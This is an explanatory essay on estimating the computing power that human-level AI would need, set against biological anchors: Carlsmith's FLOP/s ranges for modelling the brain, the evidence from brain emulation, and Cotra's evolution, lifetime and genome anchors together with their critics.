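A process inside a cell can affect what the brain does only by affecting the signals that the cell sends to other cells, so a model that receives and sends the right signals can leave out or summarise the rest of the cell's chemistry. Carlsmith first heard this argument from Dario Amodei, then a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. It gives good reason to think that such a model would be enough, but it doesn't show that a model has to represent each cell separately. According to one study that Carlsmith cites, local networks of thousands of neurons seem to vary in only about ten independent ways, so a model might use less compute by summarising whole groups of cells, although his definition excludes this saving.

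He admits that the definition is arbitrary, like the hand-picked list he rejected, because it requires synapses but not ion channels. He also admits that it is vague, like "reasonably brain-like", another definition he rejected, because it leaves open how similar "roughly the same part" has to be. He says that readers who think the question ill-posed can ignore his answer.

The calculation begins with the 1e13 to 1e15 spikes that reach synapses each second, which assumes that neurons fire at most once a second on average. Earlier estimates often assumed higher rates, sometimes a hundred spikes a second per neuron. Carlsmith prefers the lower rates largely because spikes use so much energy. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that if neurons in the cortex averaged 1.8 spikes a second, they would use more energy than the whole brain normally does.

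The next step is to decide how many FLOP each arriving spike requires. In the simplest model it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by a fixed amount, which takes one addition. An eight-bit number is probably precise enough for this, since estimates of the information stored in a synapse's strength are mostly around five bits or less. Carlsmith's upper figure is 100 FLOP. This covers a budget of 40 FLOP that Rahul Sarpeshkar proposed for the way a synapse's effect rises and fades over about 20 milliseconds, and leaves room for other complications:

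low: 1e13 spikes a second × 1 FLOP = 1e13 FLOP/s

high: 1e15 spikes a second × 100 FLOP = 1e17 FLOP/s

The model must also compute when each neuron fires. There are at least a thousand times fewer neurons than synapses, but a program may have to check each neuron many times between spikes. Applying a one-FLOP rule to 1e11 neurons a hundred times a second takes 1e13 FLOP/s. A model by Izhikevich that reproduces many of the firing patterns of real neurons takes 13 FLOP per neuron for each millisecond, or about 1e15 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Hodgkin-Huxley equations, a classic description of the ion currents that produce a spike, require about 1e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks the tasks don't require this much detail.

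Modelling learning takes additional compute because learning changes the strength of synapses. New cells and connections grow so slowly that modelling their growth should take little compute. Methods like those that train artificial networks take about twice as much compute as running the network without learning, although neuroscientists do not agree on how the brain learns. Carlsmith rounds heavily and keeps 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s as the range for the total.

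This is well below the 1e18 FLOP/s that Sandberg and Bostrom give for level 4, which also tracks individual neurons and synapses. They update every connection a thousand times a second, whether or not a spike arrives. Carlsmith points out that their method should apparently give 1e19. He counts operations at a synapse only when it receives a spike. If he had counted one FLOP per synapse per millisecond, he would have started at 1e17 to 1e18 FLOP/s, before adding complications. Ordinary neural-network programs also waste operations on inputs that are zero, so a real machine would achieve his lower figures only if its hardware and software could skip them. Two analysts can therefore agree on the level of detail and still differ by several orders of magnitude because they disagree about how often the model must update.

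### Carlsmith's probabilities

Carlsmith gives these rough probabilities for the least running compute that would be enough for the model. The last column adds them up to show the chance that the top of each range suffices:

| FLOP/s required | Probability | Chance that the top of the range is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1e13 | 15% | 15% |
| 1e13 to 1e15 | 30% | 45% |
| 1e15 to 1e17 | 30% | 75% |
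| 1e17 to 1e21 | 20% | 95% |
| Above 1e21 | 5% | |

He gives a 45% chance that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough for this brain-like model, but a better-than-even chance that it is enough for a system that may use any method.

For the requirement to be below 1e13 FLOP/s, spikes would have to be rarer than Carlsmith assumes, or a single FLOP would have to cover several of them, as it might if only a neuron's average firing rate matters. Firing decisions would also have to take less than 100 FLOP/s per neuron, and learning would have to add little. Carlsmith has the impression that many experts would find this range too low, but he gives it a 15% probability because current theories may have missed ways to model the brain more simply.

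The range from 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP/s includes the common method of counting about one operation for each spike at a synapse. It could also cover learning and more complicated neurons if the basic compute requirement is near the bottom of the range, but a higher requirement leaves less room for them. Carlsmith's best guess is that short-term changes in synapses take at least a few FLOP per spike, and the simplest common spiking model needs about 5e14 FLOP/s for firing decisions alone.

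Between 1e15 and 1e17 FLOP/s could cover Sarpeshkar's estimate for synapses, several theories of learning and the Hodgkin-Huxley equations. Carlsmith finds it very plausible that this much compute is enough, but he is much less sure that it is necessary. He sees little positive evidence that the brain requires more than 1e17 FLOP/s, though it would if important changes happen at every synapse every millisecond. Chemical and biological processes also often take a lot of compute to simulate, and the range from 1e17 to 1e21 spans four orders of magnitude, so he gives it a 20% probability.

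Requirements above 1e21 conflict with the arguments about the brain's energy use. Carlsmith still gives them a 5% probability, partly because those arguments, or the experts who accept them, might be wrong. The brain might also rely on continuous physical processes that use little energy but take enormous amounts of digital arithmetic to imitate. Part of the 5% reflects his doubt about what his definition requires.

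### The case for a very complicated neuron

The most specific evidence for a high number comes from a 2020 study by Beniaguev and colleagues, which Carlsmith discusses at length. They began with a detailed computer model of one neuron from the cortex, including its dendrites, the branching fibres on which it receives most of its inputs. They then trained an artificial neural network to predict the model's voltage and spikes, millisecond by millisecond, from random inputs to its synapses. To do this accurately, they needed a network with seven layers and 128 channels in each layer. Carlsmith estimates that it performs about 1e7 multiplications and as many additions for each millisecond of the neuron's activity:

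one neuron: 2e7 FLOP × 1,000 milliseconds a second = 2e10 FLOP/s

whole brain: 2e10 FLOP/s × 1e11 neurons = 2e21 FLOP/s

The researchers traced much of the difficulty to NMDA receptors, proteins that let current into the cell in a way that depends on its voltage. When they removed the receptors' effects, a network with a single hidden layer of 128 units was enough. This suggests that the original network had to be large partly to capture those effects, and not only because such networks are poorly suited to describing neurons.

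But the network was predicting another computer model, not a living cell in a working brain. It also predicted voltages and individual spikes very precisely, and the brain's tasks may not depend on that precision. Beniaguev and colleagues treat their network as an upper bound and think a smaller one may exist. They proposed teaching a real neuron of this kind to do something their network can do, such as recognising handwritten digits. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano is very sceptical that one neuron could do this. Predicting a system may require a large computation even if the system can't do anything comparable itself, as when a supercomputer forecasts a hurricane.

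Amodei gave a reason to expect dendrites to require less compute. Suppose a neuron adds up 1,000 inputs and applies a function that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010 FLOP. If the neuron instead has ten branches, each of which adds up 100 inputs and applies its own 10-FLOP function before the cell body combines the results, the total rises only to 1,120 FLOP. Because the dendrites form a tree, the number of branches can't exceed the number of inputs, so the total can increase at most about elevenfold. Several experts found this kind of argument plausible, and one was sceptical.

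The limit applies when the model processes every input at every time step. If it updates synapses only when spikes arrive but recalculates the dendritic branches every millisecond, 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could increase the compute by a similar factor. Carlsmith thinks dendrites are probably the largest source of uncertainty about firing decisions. But he gives only a 5% probability to the range that includes 2e21 FLOP/s, the result of a literal calculation from Beniaguev and colleagues' network.

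### What working models of nervous systems show

Researchers can find out which details matter by building a model that behaves correctly, then removing details and checking whether it still does. Sandberg and Bostrom proposed comparing models of the same system at different resolutions, with the most detailed one as the standard. Researchers have come closest to this with small circuits whose function they know.

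In crabs and lobsters, about 30 neurons in the stomach produce the rhythms that move its muscles. Models that treat each neuron as a single compartment and use Hodgkin-Huxley-type equations reproduce these rhythms well. Very different settings for the cells and synapses produce similar rhythms, so a model doesn't need to copy one animal's values exactly. But Eve Marder, an expert on this circuit, told Carlsmith that its biological details also help it change smoothly between modes of operation, which most models cannot do. A model detailed enough to reproduce a steady rhythm may therefore be too simple to reproduce the circuit's full behaviour.

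Researchers think that one neuron in a locust's collision-avoidance circuit uses processes in its dendrites and cell body to carry out a few mathematical operations, including a logarithm and a multiplication. If they are right, a program could perform the same operations directly, without simulating the biology. Engineers can identify this shortcut only because they know what the circuit is for, and nobody knows that about most of the human brain.

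A complete wiring diagram has not been enough to reproduce the behaviour of a whole animal. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986. In 2020 Carlsmith reported that no simulated worm yet behaved like a real one across a wide range of conditions. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm simulation project, told him that no model captured even half of the behaviour the worm's nervous system produces. Computing power did not seem to be the main obstacle, so the failure is not evidence that simulating a worm's neurons takes an enormous number of FLOP/s.

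Researchers have since mapped the brains of insects and built early models of them. *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) assesses 20 years of progress in recording neural activity, mapping connections and modelling the results. A summary of that report, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), identifies a shortage of good experimental data as the main barrier, ahead of hardware and algorithms. No one has recorded the activity of any organism's whole brain at single-neuron resolution. Without such recordings, it is hard to tell whether a model fails because it leaves out necessary details or because its parameters have the wrong values.

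*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, an announcement, defines a brain emulation as a model that matches a brain's parts and internal dynamics "at a chosen level of biophysical detail", which still leaves the level of detail open. It describes faithful emulations of animals with fewer than a million neurons, such as fruit flies and bees, as increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade and for a few hundred million dollars. If one succeeds, researchers could remove details step by step and watch for changes in the emulated animal's behaviour. But a result for a fly might not hold for the human brain, which has about a million times as many neurons.

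A human emulation is probably a few decades away, according to *How far are we from a human brain simulation* from the Allen Institute, a neuroscience research organisation that contributed to the report. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. Most AI developers are building something else. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) describes modern AI architectures as fundamentally different, despite the similar vocabulary.

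AI does not have to resemble a brain to do a person's work, so Carlsmith considers brain-likeness only indirectly relevant to forecasts. Requiring it would not change the estimate much if Christiano is right that the brain is close to optimal at some demanding task. Brain-likeness may also roughly indicate which systems a search can find, since evolution found the brain.

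## A system that evolution could have produced

A forecaster cares about systems that somebody will be able to make. Nobody may ever find the most efficient possible program, and the brain shows only that evolution once found something that works. A findability constraint makes the finding part of the definition, and the estimate is the least running compute needed by any system that the stated process would or could produce. Carlsmith gives five examples:

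- systems that people will in fact build, or the first of them
- systems that people would or could build with specified resources and data
- systems that a specified training procedure, such as today's machine learning, would or could find
- systems that a specified evolution-like search would or could find
- systems that an engineer "as good as evolution" at engineering could build

These constraints directly concern what it takes to create a system, so they are more useful for forecasting than a constraint on brain-likeness. But applying one requires knowing what kinds of system a given process produces, and with what data and resources.

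Two of the examples refer to evolution: one covers whatever an evolution-like search produces, and the other covers whatever an engineer as good as evolution could build by any method. Evolution changes a design in small inherited steps, and the animals at each step have to survive and reproduce. An equally skilled engineer could start again from scratch, and so might build something that no evolutionary search would reach. A search that ran ten times as long as evolution did might also find something better than the brain, but this would not change the skill an engineer needs to match what evolution has already achieved.

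### What an evolution-like search would find

The simplest version of the search repeats Earth's history exactly and finds the human brain. The estimate is then the compute needed to model the brain, so requiring that evolution could have produced the system adds nothing. This requirement adds information only if the search could turn out differently, and then somebody has to specify the search.

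They must decide what it selects for. Natural selection favours animals that leave more surviving offspring, and the ability to reason spread among our ancestors because it helped them do so. A search could instead select directly for the tasks in Carlsmith's definition, such as reviewing a scientific paper. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, notes that reproductive success in nature is often a very noisy signal, and that designed environments could test the wanted behaviour more cleanly. (TAI is short for transformative AI, which would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.)

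The search also needs a starting organism. Cotra's example is a randomly connected net of a few dozen nerve cells. Starting from an early primate would leave much less to find, but the resulting system would be based on the primate's brain, because evolution modifies existing parts.

It is hard to say how much of the organisms' world the system must include. Ahuja and Schmidt (2023), in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, spent about 15 hours trying to specify the simplest environment in which intelligence might evolve. They considered including only as much detail as human senses can perceive, but microorganisms, which our ancestors could not see, also influenced human evolution. They considered simulating a small area under a dome, but conditions inside would still depend on the climate outside. A smaller Earth would have fewer habitats and organisms, and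 therefore fewer mutations. They also considered skipping the long periods in which little changed, but they had no reliable way to identify which periods were unimportant for intelligence. They eventually gave up, and also noted that a simplified world would represent somebody's guess about what evolution could have managed with rather than what it needed.

Larger populations and longer runs let the search try more designs, so they should tend to produce better ones. Two runs with identical rules can end differently by chance, and some runs may never produce a system that performs the tasks. Requiring only that the search *could* find a design excludes almost nothing, because random mutation has some tiny chance of producing nearly any design, including the most efficient one. To define what the search *would* find, we need a standard, such as the median result of many runs, and a rule for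 the runs that fail.

The remaining choice is what the designs are made of. Suppose one search works with living cells, as evolution did, and selects for survival in an Earth-like world. Cells need food, so the search penalises brains that use a lot of energy. This search would probably produce something like an animal brain. Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s for modelling the human brain's mechanisms would then be a reasonable guess at the compute needed to run it.

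Now suppose another search selects computer programs for how well they perform the tasks, and each program may use up to 1e18 FLOP/s without penalty. A program that uses the full allowance leaves as many copies as an equally able one that uses 1e15 FLOP/s, so the search doesn't favor the one that uses less compute. The result could need a thousand times as much compute as Carlsmith's central figure for the brain. If programs that used fewer FLOP instead left more copies, the same search would move towards the unconstrained minimum, which might be far below 1e15 FLOP/s.

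Both searches are reasonable interpretations of "evolution-like". They give different answers mainly because they differ in what they penalise, and a forecaster can't use facts about neurons to decide what the search should penalise. Natural selection never penalised FLOP, since no animal performed them in the sense that a chip does.

### An engineer as good as evolution

The other evolutionary definition avoids these choices by specifying only how good the designer is. Carlsmith compares it to a framework from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. The framework uses a graph with hardware on one axis and software sophistication on the other. Each curve joins the combinations that give the same performance, so people with better software can reach that performance with less hardware.

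*How AI timelines are estimated* (AI Impacts, 2015) gives the example of Go, where a weak algorithm can compete with a strong one if it runs on much more hardware. If human-level AI allows the same trade, it could need much more or much less hardware than the brain, depending on the software. Software that is ten times worse might need a thousand times the hardware, and some software might never reach human level on any machine people could build.

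In this framework, the human brain combines "human-level hardware" with software of the quality that evolution achieved. The brain lies on the curve for human-level performance, so an engineer as good as evolution would need human-level hardware to reach that performance. This follows from the brain's position on the graph and does not give a number of FLOP/s. Getting a number requires measuring the brain's hardware separately from the quality of its software. Carlsmith's usefulness concept, which is based on what an ideal programmer could do with the brain, would be one way to separate them, but nobody has worked it out in detail.

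The graph is more useful for considering engineers who are better or worse than evolution. Suppose the brain's hardware is equivalent to 1e15 FLOP/s and, over the relevant range, software that is ten times less efficient needs ten times the hardware. Engineers whose software is a hundred times less efficient than the brain's would then need 1e17 FLOP/s. If their software later became ten times more efficient than the brain's, they would need 1e14 FLOP/s. A forecaster who uses the brain as a benchmark is assuming something about how human engineers compare with evolution, even when the forecast does not mention software.

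It is also unclear what the engineer has to be good at. Evolution produced excellent object recognition and very poor long multiplication, so "as good as evolution" describes a different level of skill for each task. Evolution also faced constraints that an engineer does not, since a brain has to grow from a single cell and keep its owner alive while it develops. We could require the engineer only to match the finished brain. But if the engineer has to be as skilled as evolution was under those constraints, then without them the engineer might need much less compute than the brain does.

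Carlsmith says that both evolutionary definitions are hard to state precisely and "quite alien to mainstream neuroscientific discourse". Neuroscientists can draw on experiments to discuss whether a neuron's dendrites do more than add up inputs, but their training does not prepare them to say what a second run of evolution would produce, or how an imaginary engineer compares with natural selection. Expert opinion on these definitions is therefore difficult to collect, and the biological evidence in Carlsmith's study does little to make up for the lack of it.

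### What the search cost

So far we have discussed the compute needed to run whatever evolution, or an equivalent process, would produce. The compute used by the search itself is a separate and far larger quantity, because each animal's life is a trial of one design and includes running that animal's brain. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, describes evolution as a very big search through possible brains and environments. Cotra's evolution anchor is an estimate of the total computation that all the animals' brains performed during this search. She uses it to estimate training compute, on the hypothesis that human methods of designing and training AI are about as efficient as natural selection.

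Her calculation needs a length of time and a rate. Almost all animals have neurons of some kind, so she dates the first nervous systems to when animals split from other complex organisms, around 600 million years ago (roughly 1e16 seconds).

To estimate the rate, she starts with nematodes, the group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. Between 1e20 and 1e22 of them are alive at any time. *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, and Cotra allows each worm 10,000 FLOP/s:

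nematodes: 1e21 worms × 1e4 FLOP/s = 1e25 FLOP/s

The 7 billion people alive when she wrote, at 1e15 FLOP/s each, add up to about 7e24 FLOP/s, which is nearly as much. But for most of the period there were few humans or none, while the number of animals with tiny nervous systems has probably stayed similar. Cotra therefore treats the average ancestor as a nematode and applies the nematode rate to the whole period:

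evolution: 1e25 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 1e41 FLOP

A single brain running at 1e15 FLOP/s would take about three billion billion years to perform 1e41 FLOP. That total also doesn't determine how much compute the resulting system needs to run. Cotra points out that a developer could use 1e41 FLOP to train a model a thousand times as large as the brain, or a smaller model on much more data. The model could also grow during training, as animals' brains did during evolution.

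She says she spent less time on this anchor than on any other. The range for the number of nematodes alone moves the total by a factor of ten in either direction. The calculation leaves out other animals with equally small nervous systems, and whatever came before true neurons. For the simplest ancestors, simulating the DNA might take more compute than simulating the nervous system.

Other considerations suggest that a deliberate search could take less computation. The number of animals depended on how many a habitat could support, and Cotra thinks populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. If a thousandth of the animals would have been enough, the total falls to 1e38. She doesn't adjust her estimate for these possible reductions, and calls leaving them out an easy fudge to make up for computation she may have missed.

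Her description also leaves it unclear whose brains should count. She defines the anchor as the computation in all animal brains, but in the derivation she attributes the 1e25 FLOP/s to "our ancestors". Most nematodes that ever lived are not our ancestors. Counting only the species in our line of descent would give a far smaller number, but it would leave out the predators, prey and competitors that influenced how those species evolved.

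Cotra centres a wide probability distribution on 1e41 FLOP, and it extends further below that value than above it. She gives the evolution anchor a weight of 10% in her overall forecast, and another 10% to the possibility that training a transformative model with 2020 methods would take even more compute. Her estimates based on a single human lifetime and on the information in the genome are at least millions of times lower.

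### Whether to pay for the world as well

Cotra counts nervous systems but not the environment they evolved in. Ahuja and Schmidt collected several criticisms of this. Jennifer Lin argued that a rerun of evolution would need a complex environment, simulated bodies to connect each brain to it, and a space of possible brain designs to search. She thought the environment could take up a significant fraction of the total compute, but did not estimate the fraction.

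The forecaster Nuño Sempere suggested existing simulations as a guide. The recommended hardware for *Minecraft*, a video game set in a world of blocks, can perform about 5e11 FLOP/s, and a Japanese supercomputer used to simulate the Earth's atmosphere had a peak of about 4e13. Ahuja and Schmidt multiplied both by the length of evolutionary history:

*Minecraft*: 5e11 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 5e27 FLOP

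atmosphere: 4e13 FLOP/s × 1e16 seconds = 4e29 FLOP

Adding either figure to 1e41 barely changes it. But each figure covers only one game or one coarse weather model, and the search has 1e21 animals that must each sense their surroundings and act on them. If the environment took 1e4 FLOP/s per animal, it would need as much compute as all the nervous systems. If every worm needed its own world as detailed to compute as *Minecraft*, the total would be 5e48 FLOP. The environment could therefore take a negligible amount of compute or far more than the nervous systems, depending on how much of it the animals can share.

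A blogger who writes as Meandering Moose went further and proposed simulating every atom. Evolution acts on DNA, the argument goes, so a true upper bound has to include the molecules. The estimate allows 1 FLOP per atom per second for 1e10 people with 1e28 atoms each, and multiplies by a million to cover other organisms and the environment:

1e10 × 1e28 × 1e6 × 1e16 seconds = 1e60 FLOP

Ahuja and Schmidt think that 1 FLOP per atom per second is much too low, because atoms affect one another and the computation required grows faster than the number of atoms. They also find the factor of a million arbitrary. But they doubt that every atom in every person mattered for the evolution of intelligence. The estimate is so large mainly because it includes simulating chemistry, and a forecaster who wants to know what it takes to produce intelligence has no obvious reason to include that.

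### Counting sunlight instead of neurons

The researcher Ege Erdil proposed a way to avoid deciding which organisms and processes to include. He treated the whole Earth as a computer with an energy supply of about 4e24 joules a year from the sun. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit at 3 kelvin, roughly the temperature of outer space, takes at least about 3e-23 joules, so the Earth's energy could pay for about 1e47 bit erasures a year. As Ahuja and Schmidt report it, Erdil then reduced this figure for four reasons:

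| Reason for the reduction | Divide by |
|---|---|
| Each FLOP probably took evolution many bit erasures | 100 to 1,000 |
| Physical systems use far more energy than the theoretical least | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| Evolution does not use most of the Earth's energy | 100 to 1,000 |
| The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, not 3 | 100 |

Together these reductions come to a factor of between 1e10 and 1e13. Erdil settled on 1e36 FLOP a year, which gives 1e45 FLOP over a billion years, or 10,000 times Cotra's total. The full range of his reductions would give a total between 1e43 and 1e46 FLOP.

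Ahuja and Schmidt liked this approach because scientists know the Earth's energy supply fairly well, and that supply limits how much computation neurons could have performed. They thought Erdil's allowance for inefficiency was still too generous, so they tried two other conversions. One uses the energy a human brain uses per FLOP, and the other uses the food energy a whole human body consumes per FLOP of brain activity. They assumed that a joule used by a person yields more computation than the average joule of sunlight, so both conversions should still overestimate the total. Their upper bounds were about 6e40 FLOP with the brain conversion and 2e40 with the body conversion, slightly below Cotra's figure. Their best guesses were about 9e37 and 2e37.

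The change in efficiency alone cannot explain these results. The Earth receives about 4e33 joules of sunlight over a billion years. A brain that uses 20 watts to perform 1e15 FLOP/s uses 2e-14 joules per FLOP, and at that efficiency the sunlight could power 2e47 FLOP. This is about three million times their upper bound for the brain, so the lower totals must depend mostly on other assumptions, and their closeness to Cotra's estimate only weakly supports it.

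Ahuja and Schmidt had serious doubts about the method themselves. They could not say exactly what Landauer's principle measures when applied to evolution. Neurons firing seems to count as information processing, but they were unsure whether the decay of dead organisms, the extinction of a species or the loss of a gene from a population does. They also pointed out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. A computer with the Earth's whole energy supply might therefore be unable to simulate the Earth, in which case that supply would not give an upper bound on the compute needed to rerun evolution. Carlsmith makes a similar objection to using Landauer's principle on the brain. Ahuja and Schmidt also called the conversion of evolution into FLOP "very weird" and suspected that FLOP may be the wrong unit for what evolution did.

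### Evidence from a search that succeeded

All these totals describe a search that succeeded. In a 2012 paper, *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, the researcher Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined what follows from that success. Several earlier writers had argued that if a blind process produced human intelligence, engineers with foresight should be able to produce it too. They could copy the process if they had enough computing power, and they could probably improve on it. This argument is the reason for treating the compute of evolution as an upper bound, and it requires no theory of intelligence.

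The weakness of this argument is that nobody could have observed evolution failing to produce intelligent life. Suppose intelligent life evolves on only one suitable planet in a billion billion. Everyone who wonders how hard it was will still live on a planet where it happened, just as they would if it happened on every second planet. So we can't tell from our own existence whether the search was easy or extremely lucky, at least if we reason this way. Philosophers call this an observation selection effect. It matters for compute because a developer who repeats a lucky search should expect to fail many times, and the failed attempts use compute too.

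Shulman and Bostrom looked for evidence that is less distorted by the selection effect. Some abilities evolved separately in several lineages, including ones that did not lead to humans. Our existence did not depend on octopuses becoming clever, so their cleverness is some evidence that evolution can produce such abilities without extraordinary luck. The timing of major steps in our own evolution is also informative. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that the objection can be partly or wholly answered, depending on disputed questions about how people should reason from their own existence.

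Ahuja and Schmidt summarise Erdil's attempt to estimate the size of the effect. He used a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which life must pass about six "hard steps", each very unlikely to happen while a planet stays habitable. In Hanson's median scenario, a civilisation that spreads through space arises on about one planet in 1e20. If a developer had to repeat the whole search 1e20 times, the compute required would rise from 1e41 to 1e61 FLOP.

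Erdil's correction is much smaller because one long run is worth more than many short ones, a point he took from the AI researcher John Schulman. The mathematics of hard steps shows why. When there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all grows roughly as the nth power of the time available:

six steps: 2,000 times as long → 2,000^6 ≈ 6e19 times the chance

four steps: 100,000 times as long → 100,000^4 = 1e20 times the chance

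A developer with six hard steps to pass could therefore make up for odds of about one in 1e20 with a run about 2,000 times as long, using 2,000 times the compute. Erdil concluded that the correction is probably no more than six orders of magnitude, which would put the evolution anchor between 1e41 and 1e47 FLOP. Hanson's figure is for civilisations that expand through space. Human-level intelligence could be more common than such civilisations, which would make the correction smaller.

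It might even be zero. Erdil also argued that the abilities specific to general intelligence all appeared within the last 10 million years. In Hanson's model the hard steps are spaced about equally on average, which would put the last one around 300 million years ago. Intelligence would have come quickly after that step, without special luck. But that date falls well inside the period that Cotra counts, so a developer who started from a net of a few dozen nerve cells would still have to get past the step, unless it had nothing to do with intelligence or the developer could supply its result directly.

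Machine learning offers evidence that doesn't depend on how lucky our planet was. AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the strategy game *StarCraft*, took about 1e23 FLOP to train. At Cotra's rate of 1e25 FLOP/s, evolution used that much in a hundredth of a second. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took an estimated 2.1e25 FLOP, or about two seconds of evolution at that rate. If developers were no more efficient than natural selection, Cotra notes, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the earliest animals with neurons, which were probably tiny and resembled jellyfish. Marius Hobbhahn, another critic of her forecast, argued that evolutionary algorithms are inefficient and proposed cutting the anchor's weight from 10% to 3%. Given these comparisons, 1e41 FLOP is still a possible upper bound but a poor guess at what developers will need.

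## A system that learns in one lifetime, as a person does

Evolution took hundreds of millions of years to produce the human brain, but each brain learns most of what its owner can do within a few decades. A forecaster can therefore choose a reference model that begins with roughly what a newborn has and learns the rest from experience. The estimate is then a figure for training compute: all the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. In her lifetime anchor, Cotra allows about 32 years, or a billion seconds, for an infant to reach peak productivity:

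one lifetime: 1e15 FLOP/s × 1e9 seconds = 1e24 FLOP

This total is only ten times the compute used to train AlphaStar, and 1e17 times less than her evolution anchor. Stopping at 16 years instead of 32 would only halve it. The brain's running compute matters much more, since Carlsmith's range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s gives totals from 1e22 to 1e26 FLOP.

### Whether childhood or evolution is the brain's training

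Engineers first write a learning algorithm and then use it to train a model. Human abilities also develop in two stages. Natural selection shapes the genome over many generations, and then each person's brain learns during their lifetime. People disagree about which stage corresponds to training.

The argument for comparing training to evolution is that both are searches that keep whatever works better, without anyone designing the result. Evolution produced a brain that learns new skills from little experience. Cotra thinks a transformative model may need this ability, and that developers may have to train a model to learn well, which researchers call meta-learning. If so, a child's learning would correspond to a finished model picking up an unfamiliar game, and an estimate of 1e24 FLOP would leave out most of the compute used in training.

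In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (artificial general intelligence), Byrnes (2021) argues for comparing training to learning within a lifetime. He compares the genome to the code that engineers write, and the adult to the trained model. The program has no counterpart to evolution because engineers write the code themselves.

His evidence is partly historical. People learned to fly by studying birds and aerodynamics and building machines by trial and error, without evolving designs over generations. People also invented the well-known learning algorithms directly. AlphaStar's learning algorithm was complicated, but people wrote every part of it, except perhaps the values of some adjustable settings.

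Byrnes also thinks automated search is a poor way to find a learning algorithm. It works well for image classifiers, which are too complicated to write by hand but run so quickly that a computer can test them millions of times. Learning algorithms tend to follow simple principles and take a long time to run. If each candidate needed a month to build up an understanding of the world, developers could run only 120 in a row in ten years. They could run many candidates side by side, but Byrnes expects them to inspect the early results and fix the code themselves.

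Byrnes thought the comparison with evolution would fit best if training produced a system that already knew a lot about the world and could keep expanding its knowledge without further training. One training run would then have done what evolution and childhood together do for a person. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, partly fit this description because it knew a lot and could work some things out from the text it was given. Byrnes thought the full combination unlikely, partly because the more a model already knows, the less its training rewards learning, but he did not rule it out. If later GPT models did become AGI, he expected them to do so by continuing to train while in use, much as people keep learning while they think.

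Language models seem to need far more training compute, relative to the compute needed to run them, than a human lifetime provides, and far less than the evolution anchor assumes. Dividing a lifetime's 1e24 FLOP by the brain's 1e15 FLOP/s gives 1e9 seconds, and the same division for the evolution anchor gives 1e26 seconds. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes reports that extrapolating from language models gives 1e16 seconds, about ten million times the lifetime figure, and that he has no great explanation for that gap.

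### What the newborn already has

The lifetime sum counts only the computation in one person's brain after birth. It leaves out what it took to produce everything the child inherits or receives from others, and a developer would have to supply some equivalent of those things.

Some of this is innate wiring. Cotra suggests that babies may be born with a rough sense of what faces look like, how languages are structured and how objects move. Developers might need trial and error to build in the same expectations, or extra training to make up for their absence.

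Byrnes thinks people learn almost all their knowledge after birth. The genome holds less than a gigabyte, and only part of that could encode knowledge, while the neocortex, the largest part of the cortex, has more than 100 trillion synapses. A reader pointed out that the number of synapses doesn't measure stored information, since synapses in a perfectly regular grid would store none. Byrnes later accepted the correction, but he thinks his conclusion holds. Even so, evolution may have refined the learning algorithm itself, which some people compare to an algorithm tuned over millions of lifetimes. Byrnes expects a small team of programmers could find the settings that matter.

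A newborn also inherits signals that direct its learning. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes a 2016 proposal that evolution gave the brain many specialised cost functions, or measures of error, which may train different parts of the cortex. It also describes how Byrnes divides the brain into a learning subsystem and one that steers it. He expects developers to ignore most of the human steering system and write their own rewards, adjusting them until the system learns what they want. But he says a capable learning algorithm will not necessarily reach human-level intelligence, because the result depends on its rewards, size and surroundings. A developer could therefore copy the brain's learning algorithm, use 1e24 FLOP and still get a system that had learned little of use.

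Needing a body would affect training time more than training FLOP. If a system had to spend tens of thousands of hours handling real objects and talking to people, faster chips would not shorten those hours. Byrnes considers such a requirement highly unlikely and expects videos, books and virtual environments to provide most of the experience. At AlphaStar's training speed, 1e24 FLOP would take about 140 days, so the system would get about 80 seconds of experience every second.

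That speed is possible only if the work can be divided among many chips. Commenters on *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (Byrnes 2021) suggested that many copies could learn different things at once and pool the results, as machine-learning systems already do. Byrnes was cautiously optimistic about this, but noted that some subjects must be learned in order, as people learn multiplication before exponentiation.

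Teachers and culture are the largest omission if we count the computation that produced them. Epoch AI estimates that about 100 billion people have ever lived. If each had performed a full lifetime's computation, the total would be 1e35 FLOP, though many died young and most of their thinking left no record. A developer doesn't have to repeat that work, because the books already exist. Early humans had no such stock of ideas, and Byrnes notes that they had little reason to share ideas when nobody was listening, or to listen when nobody was sharing. A learning algorithm as good as ours might therefore have achieved much less in their surroundings.

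The estimate also describes an ordinary adult, and exceptional adults are harder to produce. Suppose one dedicated Go student in 10,000 becomes a world champion. If a developer's training runs varied as much as people do, the developer might need 10,000 runs, or 1e28 FLOP in total, to produce one champion. The developer could then copy that system without further training.

### The genome as a price for the inheritance

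Cotra's genome anchor tries to estimate what it would cost to find the inherited part. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, each of which can take one of four values and so holds two bits:

3e9 base pairs × 2 bits ÷ 8 bits per byte = 7.5e8 bytes

She gives the model about one parameter, or adjustable setting, per byte. It performs about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second (the processing that corresponds to one second of human thought). That rate is ten times her central figure for the brain.

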